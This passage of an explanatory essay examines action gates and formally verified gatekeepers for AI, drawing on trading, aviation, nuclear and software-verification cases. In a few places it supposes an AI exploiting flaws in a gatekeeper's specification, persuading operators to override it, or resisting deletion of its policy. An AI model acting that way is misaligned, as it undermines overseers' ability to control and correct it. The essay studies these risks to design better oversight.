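| Blocked by the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. In the first five minutes, an index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million, and two British regulators fined it a total of nearly £62 million.

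Only about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket was sold, but that was 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. The safety checks were only part of the reason the sales were not larger. The trading algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the whole day, and a faster one could have sold far more in 14 minutes.

The blocks that the trader couldn't override checked one stock at a time, stopping any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. London had no block on a basket's total size. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. That block would have stopped the entire basket, but it would have let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion.

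In London, baskets above $100 million triggered only a warning. The warning couldn't show this basket's total value because prices were missing. It was also one of 711 messages in a window that displayed 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss every warning without scrolling down. If the software had blocked any basket it couldn't value, it would have stopped this one.

Some of the automatic suspensions were also set to trigger too late. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff had raised one control's threshold for suspending trading in a stock from a 5 per cent price move to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the setting until after the accident. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Its members were phoning other trading desks to find out why the market was falling. The trader eventually noticed the mistake in a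 separate risk system.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the bank's soundness, adds that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Approving a power grid and a gas network separately has the same weakness, though here the systems were all inside one company.

### Why these gates stayed small

An interlock's authority stays small because its function is fixed. A system with a level sensor and a pump switch can't determine whether the waterworks should buy a different chemical. Engineers would have to install more equipment, write new logic and test it to give the system another job, so each extension is slow and expensive.

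These gates also use few measurements. Level, pressure, price and order size are easy to obtain and to compare with a limit, and nobody has to predict how customers or voters will respond. A broker's check rejects an order above the limit whether the cause is fraud, a typing error or a good investment idea.

A local owner sets the limits, too. The refinery's safety system has no power over the refinery next door, and a broker can't block another broker's customers. Citigroup's London and New York desks had different limits even though both belonged to the same group.

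Refusing an action also does relatively little harm in these settings. Many plants can stop safely, and an order that never leaves the broker doesn't disturb the market, whereas a power grid has to keep running.

The same narrowness leaves dangers that no single gate can detect. If 100 brokers each sell $50 million of shares at once, every order may be within its broker's limit, but the market must absorb $5 billion of sales. Market controls have grown most where the danger comes from many firms acting together.

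### From one broker to the whole market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent.

Market-wide controls came before the rule for individual brokers, so what followed the flash crash wasn't the expansion of a small gate. American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) proposed the broker rule in January 2010, several months before the flash crash.

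After the flash crash, they added controls between those two levels. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013, they began replacing these pauses with price bands, under a system called limit up-limit down. If a large company's shares have recently averaged $100, the normal band is 5 per cent either side, so nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

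Regulators also made the market-wide circuit breakers more sensitive by lowering the first threshold from a 10 per cent fall to a 7 per cent fall, measured against the previous day's close of the S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

These controls bind every trader, including those whose own brokers have excellent checks, but they measure little more than prices and time. They don't predict what an order will do, check who sent it or model the economy. Their authority reaches much further than a broker's, but they model only a tiny area. The gate for the small power grid had narrow authority but had to model a large area, because it had to account for the gas network.

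This weakens the argument that gatekeepers will stay confined because the world is hard to model. A government could stop all AI agents from making payments whenever reported losses passed some threshold, without modeling what the agents were doing. Such a rule might stop a lot of harmless business, but it would be easy to apply to everyone.

A gatekeeper with wide authority can still be unreliable if its checks are crude. A 4 per cent fall like Europe's in 2022 would be too small to trigger an American market-wide circuit breaker. Price bands on individual shares might have slowed the sales, but blocking the basket at Citigroup would have prevented them.

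Exchanges and regulators added their own gates above the broker's without expanding the broker's authority. Something similar could happen with AI, with each company keeping a narrow gatekeeper and a regulator adding a simple limit on all of them.

### When the gate needs a broad model

Much of this experience applies directly to gatekeepers, especially the lessons about where to put the check and what to do when data is missing. It's harder to conclude that gatekeepers would fail as rarely as interlocks do. Engineers can test a valve repeatedly and record how often similar valves stick. They can't estimate this way how often a model of a hospital will omit something important, because the next omission may be unlike any in the records. Valve failures are also accidental, whereas an AI might search for whatever the model leaves out.

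A gatekeeper would also be hard to isolate. After Triton, the FBI advised plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and to use one-way connections for programs that need data from them. That suits a controller that reads its own sensors, but a gatekeeper for a power grid also needs weather forecasts, market data and guarantees from its neighbours, and an attacker could falsify any of these. If the gatekeeper refuses all actions when a feed fails, an attacker could force a switch to the backup controller by cutting the connection.

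A broad model would also remove some of the barriers that keep an interlock's authority narrow. A gatekeeper that already reads fuel contracts and forecasts demand could start judging purchases after a change to its specification, perhaps without new equipment. Its owner and the law could still limit its remit, but its equipment would limit it much less than an interlock's does.

Using AI to build the gate brings back the problem of the shared level sensor. Suppose an AI proposes a dangerous order once in every 1,000 orders, and its gatekeeper misses 1 in 1,000 of those. If their mistakes are independent, one order in a million is dangerous and gets through. But suppose both learned the same error about how a transformer behaves, and that error causes a tenth of the dangerous orders. The gatekeeper would miss all of those, so about one order in 10,000 would be dangerous and get through, roughly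 100 times as many.

A proof checker wouldn't catch a false assumption in the world model. Separate teams could build the two models from different data, although AI systems trained on the same scientific papers might share mistakes. An ordinary interlock would offer more independent protection against the dangers it can measure. A float switch on the water tank could cut power to the pump at 86 units, whatever the AI and its gatekeeper predicted about the rain.

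## How much trust does a "proved safe" verdict deserve?

How much an operator needs a float switch as well as a gatekeeper depends on how often proofs rest on mistakes. A proof establishes that the specification holds in the model, provided the checker works and the assumptions are true. The operator wants to know whether the real tank will overflow, and there are four places where an error could make the answer different:

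- **The model.** Engineers assume that rain and leaks add at most 3 units per step, and one day they add 4.
- **The specification.** It limits the level in the tank but doesn't mention the pressure in the pipes.
- **The checker.** It accepts a faulty proof, or another program misreads its result.
- **The match with the real system.** Engineers verify one version of the pump software and a technician installs another.

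Suppose a proof limits the risk of harm to 0.01 per cent, and each of these four places has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error. The chance of at least one error is then up to 4 per cent. The operator can conclude only that the risk is no higher than 4.01 per cent, about 400 times the proven limit. The real risk may be far lower, because many errors do no harm, but the proof can't establish that. Making the proven limit ten times stricter would reduce the total only to 4.001 per cent.

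### An argument from 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. Mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, restated it and used the result. Even then, mistakes can last. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read a program's proof so carefully. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification.

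That part of the argument now looks weak, because people don't have to read a proof that a small program can check. They also predicted that no verifier would ever approve a complex real-life program, but the seL4 microkernel passed verification thirty years later. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that programming-language researchers, with help from AI, increasingly put their results in machine-checkable form.

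Another objection from De Millo and colleagues has held up better. A requirement starts as an informal wish, so somebody has to translate it into a formal specification, and that step can't itself be formal. Specifications for real systems are also long and peculiar. They mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can never completely guarantee how a program will perform when it runs on a computer. He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process.

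The logician Jon Barwise recounts the replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that engineers can model a computer down to its logic gates, and that a physical gate behaves very much like its mathematical counterpart. If that small difference ruled out useful conclusions, they said, physical science would be impossible too. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides and accused supporters of verification of overselling it.

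Barwise thought a proof about a computer deserved as much trust as any other applied mathematics, if the evidence for its model was equally good. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. Fetzer's objection is therefore fairly weak for a microchip, but it is more serious for a gatekeeper whose world model covers an epidemic or a hospital, because people didn't design those from parts they understand as well as logic gates.

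Barwise also warned against treating a model as if it were the thing it represents, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. He wrote that mathematicians do this naturally while they work on a proof but have to stop when they finish.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 still test the code they assumed was correct, the configurations they didn't verify, the kernel's timing and whether its interface does what they intended. But testing can't replace the proof. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a fault that no ordinary test drive would reveal.

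### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers so that a service can survive the failure of one of them. The researchers read the code and specifications, then tested the systems with lost, duplicated and reordered network messages. They found 16 bugs:

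| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside a request, after which the server returned wrong values |
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet its specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that every program had passed |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules that keep the copies consistent. In four widely used systems without such proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The total numbers of bugs aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But the absence of protocol bugs suggests that verification worked where the developers applied it. An error in verified code can pass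 verification only if an error in the specification or the verifier hides it.

The connecting code, the specifications and the auxiliary tools typically totaled only a few hundred lines. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. A gatekeeper needs similar code to read sensors and send approved commands, and a proof about its decisions wouldn't cover that code.

To demonstrate one of the specification bugs, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a server so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. On a power grid, a server like that could carry out one order twice, adding 200 megawatts instead of 100. The developers replied that they had known the specification didn't cover duplicates and didn't consider this a bug. Two groups of experts with the same formal specification disagreed about what a "correct"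 server had to do.

The tool that passed every program did so because it failed to detect that its prover was crashing. The crashes came from incompatible files in the prover's package. After a crash, the verifier printed a normal summary followed by a message about the crash, but another program stopped reading after it found no errors in the summary. The tool would have accepted a program that asserted that false was true. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs had no known fault, so a small, trusted checker isn't enough if other software can misreport its answer.

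The study covered only three prototypes, so its proportions may not apply to other systems.

### A compiler that random tests could not break

A compiler turns a program into instructions that a processor can run. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in the language C. Each program has only one correct result, so they ran it through several compilers and compared the results of running the compiled versions. A compiler whose result differed from the rest was probably wrong.

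"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported over three years. Every compiler tested had silently produced wrong code for some valid program, including CompCert, which had a formal proof. Six of the CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover, and one of them could make a program conclude that −1 was greater than 1.

Two others came from a gap in CompCert's model of a processor. The model left out the fact that one part of an instruction holds only 16 bits, enough for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and the compiler tried to put −44,432 there. The assembler, a separate program that handles the compiler's output, caught the mistake, playing the same role as the float switch on the tank.

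CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code. No other compiler they tested did as well. Lipton was one of the three critics from 1979, and a 2019 post on his blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quoted this result.

According to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith still found several cases in later versions of CompCert that the developers had missed, in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. Stopping this way is much safer than producing wrong code.

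CompCert is the best evidence here that a proof can deserve a lot of trust. But its developers could base their specification on a published standard for C and compare their processor model with the processor's manual. A gatekeeper for AI actions in a hospital would need a model of the hospital, and nobody has a comparably complete description to check that model against.

### Two proofs and a broken Wi-Fi connection

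When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to create a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure and, separately, the encryption. But in 2017, when the handshake was 14 years old, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using.

Reinstalling the key resets a counter that supplies nonces, which are numbers the device must use only once with each key. The encryption combines each message *m* with a stream of bits *k*, which depends on the key and the nonce. In simplified form:

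*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*

The symbol ⊕ means that the device flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. If it uses the same key and nonce for two messages, the stream is the same for both, and an attacker who combines the two encrypted messages gets:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

The stream has cancelled out. An attacker who can guess one message can now work out the other.

The encryption was secure only if nonces never repeated, and the proof about the handshake didn't guarantee that. Engineers who connect two gatekeepers could make the same mistake of relying on an assumption that nothing guarantees. Contracts like those for the gas and power networks would require them to write down each assumption and find a guarantee that matched it, but this would help only with assumptions they knew about.

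### When AI writes the specification

AI can now write both specifications and proofs, which makes it easier to prove the wrong thing. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software, and a verifier accepted every required proof. One program, for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, packed two bits of a message into each number, which was right for the scheme's smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. Tests of the smallest size also passed, and the researchers found the error only when they tested the larger sizes against known answers.

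*Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a related problem, "semantic hallucination", in which a formal statement passes the proof software's check, perhaps with a complete proof, but doesn't mean what its author intended. Common causes include missing assumptions and mistakes about whether a claim covers every case or only some. The paper cites a 2025 report by Alexeev, who found many such errors in formal versions of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

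One wrong logical symbol in a specification can make a gate approve unsafe actions. Suppose engineers want the tank's gate to approve an order only if the level sensor is working *and* the predicted level is at most 90. An AI writes that *if* the sensor is working, the predicted level must be at most 90. When the sensor breaks, this condition is true whatever the level, so the gate approves every order. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists confusion between "and" and "if" among the faults it found in specifications for AI-written programs. Some faulty specifications had passed a check that they were equivalent to a reference version, and were discovered only when the AI model Claude tried to write proofs from them.

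An AI can also introduce a false assumption. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), Claude turned a human proof into a formal one and stated assumptions about a term before defining it. Someone could have derived a contradiction from these assumptions and used it to prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. Claude's proof didn't use this flaw, and reviewers found it. A gatekeeper would need equally careful reviewers, because an AI searching for ways to get its actions approved might find and use such a flaw.

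De Millo and colleagues warned that comparing a program with its specification is useful only if the two were derived independently. If one AI writes both from the same misreading of a request, the program and specification will agree.

These studies concern software and mathematics, so they don't show how often an AI would misstate a specification for a power grid. An error there might also take longer to find, since nobody can cause a blackout just to test the specification.

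### How one verdict becomes general clearance

A proof can be right and still mislead people who hear about it second-hand. Suppose the verifier approves the AI's orders at the waterworks, and the result passes through several organisations:

| Who states it | Statement |
|---|---|
| Verifier | If rain and leaks add at most 3 units per step and the drain removes 5, these orders keep the tank at or below 90 units |
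| Engineer | The AI can't overfill the tank |
| Manager | The AI is proved safe |
| Insurer | Waterworks with proved-safe AI pay a lower premium |
| Regulator | Every waterworks must use proved-safe AI |

The engineer's summary leaves out the proof's assumptions, and the manager's leaves out which property was proved, so the regulator acts on a claim that is no longer limited to pumps. If the company then lets the AI choose chemical doses, the regulator may expect the same gatekeeper to approve them, even though its model contains no chemistry. In this industry-wide case of Barwise's fallacy, the gatekeeper's remit would have grown because people misunderstood an old verdict, even though nobody had improved the model.

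People may also read "not proved safe" as "unsafe". A competitor might have run its pumps on a simple controller for 20 years without an accident, but if nobody has written a proof for that controller, the competitor could lose the discount or even permission to operate.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's verdict **automation bias**. De Millo and colleagues expected something similar from verification. They imagined a programmer whose screen displays "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program matches its specification, but not how reliable it is or what happens outside its limits. De Millo and colleagues also feared a "Titanic effect", in which designers who felt sure of a system would remove its backup protections, so that any failure would be massive.

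Their main example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. This is evidence about a few designers' plans, not about how operators, insurers or regulators respond to a certificate, so the evidence that people would overtrust gatekeepers is still indirect.

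A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of plant operators the same flawed plan, tell one group that software had "formally verified" it, and compare how many in each group found the flaw. A third group could see the full verification statement, including its assumptions.

Formal proofs don't impress everyone. Pomerantz, writing as a business manager in *Letter to the Editor* (1979), said he had enjoyed an essay attacking verification and that it had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Like the manager at the waterworks, he drew a general policy from a technical argument, but he reached the opposite conclusion. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later complained, in a note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), that the essay had left readers to choose between ignoring verification and accepting an unrealistic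 version of it.

### Checking what the proof takes for granted

Engineers can test the specification by breaking the system on purpose. If they disable a safety feature and the system still passes, the specification probably doesn't require that feature. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with random changes to the code. Their tool rediscovered the gap about duplicate requests after an average of 18 attempts in one function but 8,015 in another. The method can't reveal that the designers left a feature out of both the system and the specification.

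Engineers can test the checker by giving it proofs it should reject, and can design it to report failure whenever anything unexpected happens. These methods, together with tests of the connecting code, detected 13 of the 16 bugs in the three verified systems. But the researchers built their tests after finding the bugs, so the tests would probably catch a smaller share of the bugs in a new system.

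For specifications written by AI, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes translating the formal version back into ordinary language. A language model then checks whether each clause matches one in the original request and scores the match. The tank's faulty rule would come back as "if the sensor is working", which a reader might notice.

*claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) measures how well such checks work, using 3,234 pairs of a written requirement and a formal statement. A third of the formal statements had been reworded without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits. The score averages how often the judge recognises faithful statements and how often it recognises unfaithful ones. Amster's method scored 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points higher than asking a language model a single question. This gain is useful, but the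 method still relies on a language model to judge whether the statement faithfully expresses the requirement.

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can confirm that a specification is right. A gatekeeper's "user" may be a whole town whose residents want different things from the waterworks. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants software that shows reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such software could make reviewers' work easier, as long as they have time to consider every case.

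A certificate could state the property, the version of the model, the assumptions and the exact software it covers, so that the verdict isn't treated as general clearance. It could expire when any of these change, and run-time monitoring could suspend it when measurements contradict the model. An insurer could then offer a discount for protection against overflow alone, and a regulator could require a new certificate before the AI chose chemical doses. The certificate should name the tank in its first line, since neither the insurer nor the regulator would have to read further.

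## Can people overrule a gatekeeper in an emergency?

If a certificate depends on a mistaken model, the person standing next to the tank may notice before any monitor does. An **override** is a human decision that sets aside a gatekeeper's verdict. It can stop an action that the gate allowed, as when an operator sees water running down the outside of the tank and switches off a pump that the gate let the AI start. It can also force through an action that the gate blocked, as when the fire brigade wants more water in the tank to fight a warehouse fire and the operator starts the pump anyway.

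When someone stops an action, the system usually loses only some performance. The backup controller takes over, and the proof still holds because the gate had already checked that the backup could keep the tank safe. Forcing an action through gives up the guarantee, since the gate blocked the action because it couldn't find a proof of safety. A waterworks could therefore let almost anyone on site stop an action, but should be much more careful about who can force one through.

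### Putting the operator into the proof

If the model of the tank leaves out the operator, the proof shows only that the tank won't overflow as long as nobody touches the pump. For the proof to cover a waterworks with people in it, engineers have to model what those people can do, much as they model rain.

The tank with the slow drain holds 80 units and must stay at or below 90, and the gate let the AI add up to 4. Suppose the engineers install an emergency button that lets the operator add up to 2 more units, once, without the gate's approval. If the AI adds 4, the worst case is now 80 + 4 + 2, plus 3 units of rain and leaks in each of the two steps before the drain takes effect, which makes 92. The gate can therefore let the AI add only 2 units, even if nobody ever presses the button. If the button could add 10 units, the tank could go above 90 even when the AI added nothing, and no proof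 of safety would be possible.

Many emergency overrides have no such limit, because people want them for situations that the model got wrong. A proof can then cover only the time until someone uses the override. How much of the guarantee still holds after that depends on what the person changed.

In the toy transformer example, the certificate at 86 degrees limits the chance of ever reaching 100 degrees to 1 in 16,384. If an operator forces through an order that heats the transformer to 90, the limit rises 16-fold to 1 in 1,024, but the formula behind it is still valid. If she also switches off a cooling fan, so that the temperature is as likely to rise as to fall each minute, the formula no longer applies. A random walk of that kind eventually reaches every temperature, so the transformer is certain to overheat at some point unless somebody intervenes.

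The gate could carry on with a new, weaker limit after the forced order, but after the change to the fan it should suspend the certificate until engineers have updated the model. It can do either only if it has a record of what she did, so building the override into the control system is safer than leaving people to pull out fuses.

### Pilots against an automatic function

Without an override, nobody can correct a wrong model in time. Engineers might need weeks to revise the model of the tank and prove the result, while a flood takes an hour. But if the override is easy to use, the gate can't stop an action that someone is determined to take. The AI could also persuade the operator to use the override by claiming that the gate's model is out of date, which would sometimes be true.

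Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when people can't easily overrule a protective system. An automatic function called MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the switches on his control column, but it kept starting again. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

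The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. So an override existed, but Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the captain of flight 610 had to work out what was happening while trying to counteract it.

In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail. This left them with a hand-operated wheel for adjusting it, and at their speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. Power to the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

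MCAS was much cruder than a gatekeeper, and it moved the aircraft directly instead of checking orders. But a backup controller also operates the plant directly, so it could do the same kind of harm if it acted on a faulty sensor. An operator who switches off the backup controller needs other controls that still work in the state in which it left the plant.

### What the operators switched off at Chernobyl

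*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, withdrew important parts of a story often told as the opposite case, in which operators at Chernobyl disabled the protection and destroyed the reactor in 1986. The first international report, based on Soviet accounts, had said much the same six years earlier.

Safety systems at Chernobyl were easy to override. Operators could bypass automatic shutdown signals by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the written procedures allowed this in some circumstances. For the test that led to the accident, staff disabled the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's authorisation. They removed the pump fuses and padlocked the valves shut, according to IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers. But the reactor then ran at half power for about 11 hours without emergency cooling, which nobody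 had planned. The IAEA's advisers think this didn't affect the accident, though they treat it as a sign of a poor safety culture.

The operators also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. The first report claimed that this shutdown "would have saved the reactor". The 1992 report rejects that claim because shutting down was dangerous. When fully raised control rods began to descend, the graphite sections attached to them pushed water out of the lower part of the core. This increased the nuclear reaction there before the absorbing part of the rods could reduce it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The IAEA concludes that the emergency shutdown just before the surge in power may well have been the decisive factor in the accident.

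Engineers had discovered the effect at another plant in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised design changes, but never made them.

Chernobyl is therefore stronger evidence that stopping can be dangerous than that people should not be allowed to disable protection. A gatekeeper's stop button is safe only if the backup controller can take over from the plant's state at that moment. After somebody has forced an action through, there may be no proof that it can.

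### Pulling up at the last moment

The US Air Force has found a better balance with a system that stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Such crashes caused 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Air Force Magazine. The aircraft already had six warning systems, but many of the warnings came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate stayed the same.

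The newer system, Auto-GCAS, constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. In tests, pilots didn't want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The system therefore waits until a pilot would have between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react, then rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. This leaves pilots free to do almost anything they would choose to do. Auto-GCAS works much like the action gate on the tank, which lets the AI continue as long as the backup can still prevent an overflow.

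The designers had to decide how much control to leave the pilot during the recovery. At first, the pilot could override everything. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a note from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, quotes Mark Skoog as explaining that the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height because of a 0.3-second override. The team therefore locked the controls that roll and turn the aircraft. The pilot can still pull up harder than the system does, and the first pilot it saved did so, recovering about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

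Pilots can also end the recovery at any time (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*), either with a paddle switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. Both methods let a pilot who is sure the system is wrong override it at once, and a confused pilot is unlikely to use either by accident.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division put the figure at 13 or more pilots and at least 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, so it has a commercial interest in the figure, but there are few enough cases that people can examine each one.

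The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin don't always agree about what counts as a save. For the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system, the Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The totals also don't show how often pilots switched the system off, or whether doing so ever led to a crash.

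Auto-GCAS acts by default and lets the pilot override it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the pilots it saved, a trainee who had lost consciousness. He would have died if the system had needed his permission to act.

The system succeeds largely because its task is narrow. The ground doesn't move, and engineers know how an F-16 flies, so they can calculate the last safe moment to pull up. A hospital gatekeeper couldn't wait until the last safe moment to intervene, because nobody could calculate when that would be.

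### When most refusals are false

Hospitals have plenty of experience with warnings that come too often. Their prescribing software alerts doctors to allergies, duplicate prescriptions and drugs that interact badly, and doctors can usually override the alerts. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors are careless. A 2014 study of American outpatient clinics by Karen Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode about 53 per cent of alerts. Reviewers checked a sample of those overrides and judged about 53 per cent of them appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, prescribers rightly dismissed about 28 and wrongly dismissed about 25. They seem to have learned from the false alarms to dismiss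 real ones as well.

Default refusal will also produce many false alarms. Suppose a gate refuses 1,000 orders a year and only 10 of them are dangerous. If its operators have learned that refusals are usually wrong, and override 90 per cent of them without distinguishing safe orders from dangerous ones, about nine dangerous orders will go ahead.

Engineers then collect better data and narrow the credal sets. The gate now refuses only 50 orders, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Operators take these refusals more seriously and force through only 20 per cent of the refused orders. On average, about two of the nine dangerous orders go ahead, plus the one the gate missed. The more permissive gate is safer, although it misses an order that the stricter gate caught. The numbers are invented, but pilots reacted to the F-16's early warnings in much the same way.

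An operator could better judge whether people still trust the gate by reporting the override rate and the share of overrides that turn out to be justified, as well as the number of orders the gate refused.

### Ways to limit an override

Chemical plants regularly have to bypass their safety systems, for instance to replace a sensor without stopping production. Each bypass usually needs written permission that names the function being bypassed, a time limit and a visible signal in the control room. Under IEC 61511, the plant also needs other protection while the bypass is in place. At the waterworks, someone might stand by the tank with a hand on the pump switch for the hour it takes to change the level sensor.

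The chief engineer at Chernobyl had given permission for the bypass, so permission alone is not enough. If the bypass had ended automatically, the staff would have had to ask again when the test was delayed. When a bypass of a gatekeeper ends, control could return to the backup controller, provided the plant is still in a state that controller can handle.

Another safeguard is to require two people to approve an override. In the Citigroup case, a single trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings. If each person would wrongly approve 1 in 10 dangerous requests, and they judge independently, both will approve only 1 in 100. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 1 in 10. The second person should therefore see the gate's reasons for refusing before hearing the first person's opinion.

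Finding two people at three in the morning may take too long. Many hospitals handle a similar problem by letting a doctor open a restricted patient record in an emergency, which is called "break-glass" access. The software records who did it and why, and somebody reviews the case afterwards. A waterworks could let one operator force through a single named order for ten minutes, with every other check still running. The review would discourage abuse, and if the operator was right, the engineers would also have found an error in their model or a range that is too wide, which they could correct before the next emergency.

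Dalrymple's 2022 open agency design included a slower remedy, in which people could delete the top-level policy and repeat the modelling, training and checking. Kolly and Segerie say this is useful for malfunctions caused by bugs, but less useful for an AI that pursues the wrong goals, because it might resist. They also mention requiring several policies to agree before anything happens, as with the triple computers in some aircraft.

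The design's time limits also let people change course, but if the limit is a week, they might have to wait six days to correct a mistake. Neither reversion nor a time limit undoes what the policy has already built. A city would also still need someone to run its water supply while the modellers started again.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

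These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The stop button fits a gatekeeper well, because the backup controller is designed to bring the plant to a safe state. The right to override is harder to apply. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of water, gas and electricity supplies, so a gatekeeper that itself uses AI might count as a high-risk system. Its refusals would then be outputs that people must be able to override. A provider could argue that a proportionate override needs two people and a time limit, but probably couldn't leave out the override without a good reason. A gatekeeper that is only a conventional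 proof checker might fall outside the rule. Courts and regulators have yet to settle such cases.

Article 14 does require two people in one situation, when an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

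The article also asks providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but that may not be enough to make oversight work. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an expert named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". He adds that people often judge AI decisions badly, partly because they can't always tell how the system reached them. An operator who wants to overrule a proof would face a similar difficulty unless the gate could show her the assumption or sequence of events that led to the refusal.

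### Milliseconds and whole industries

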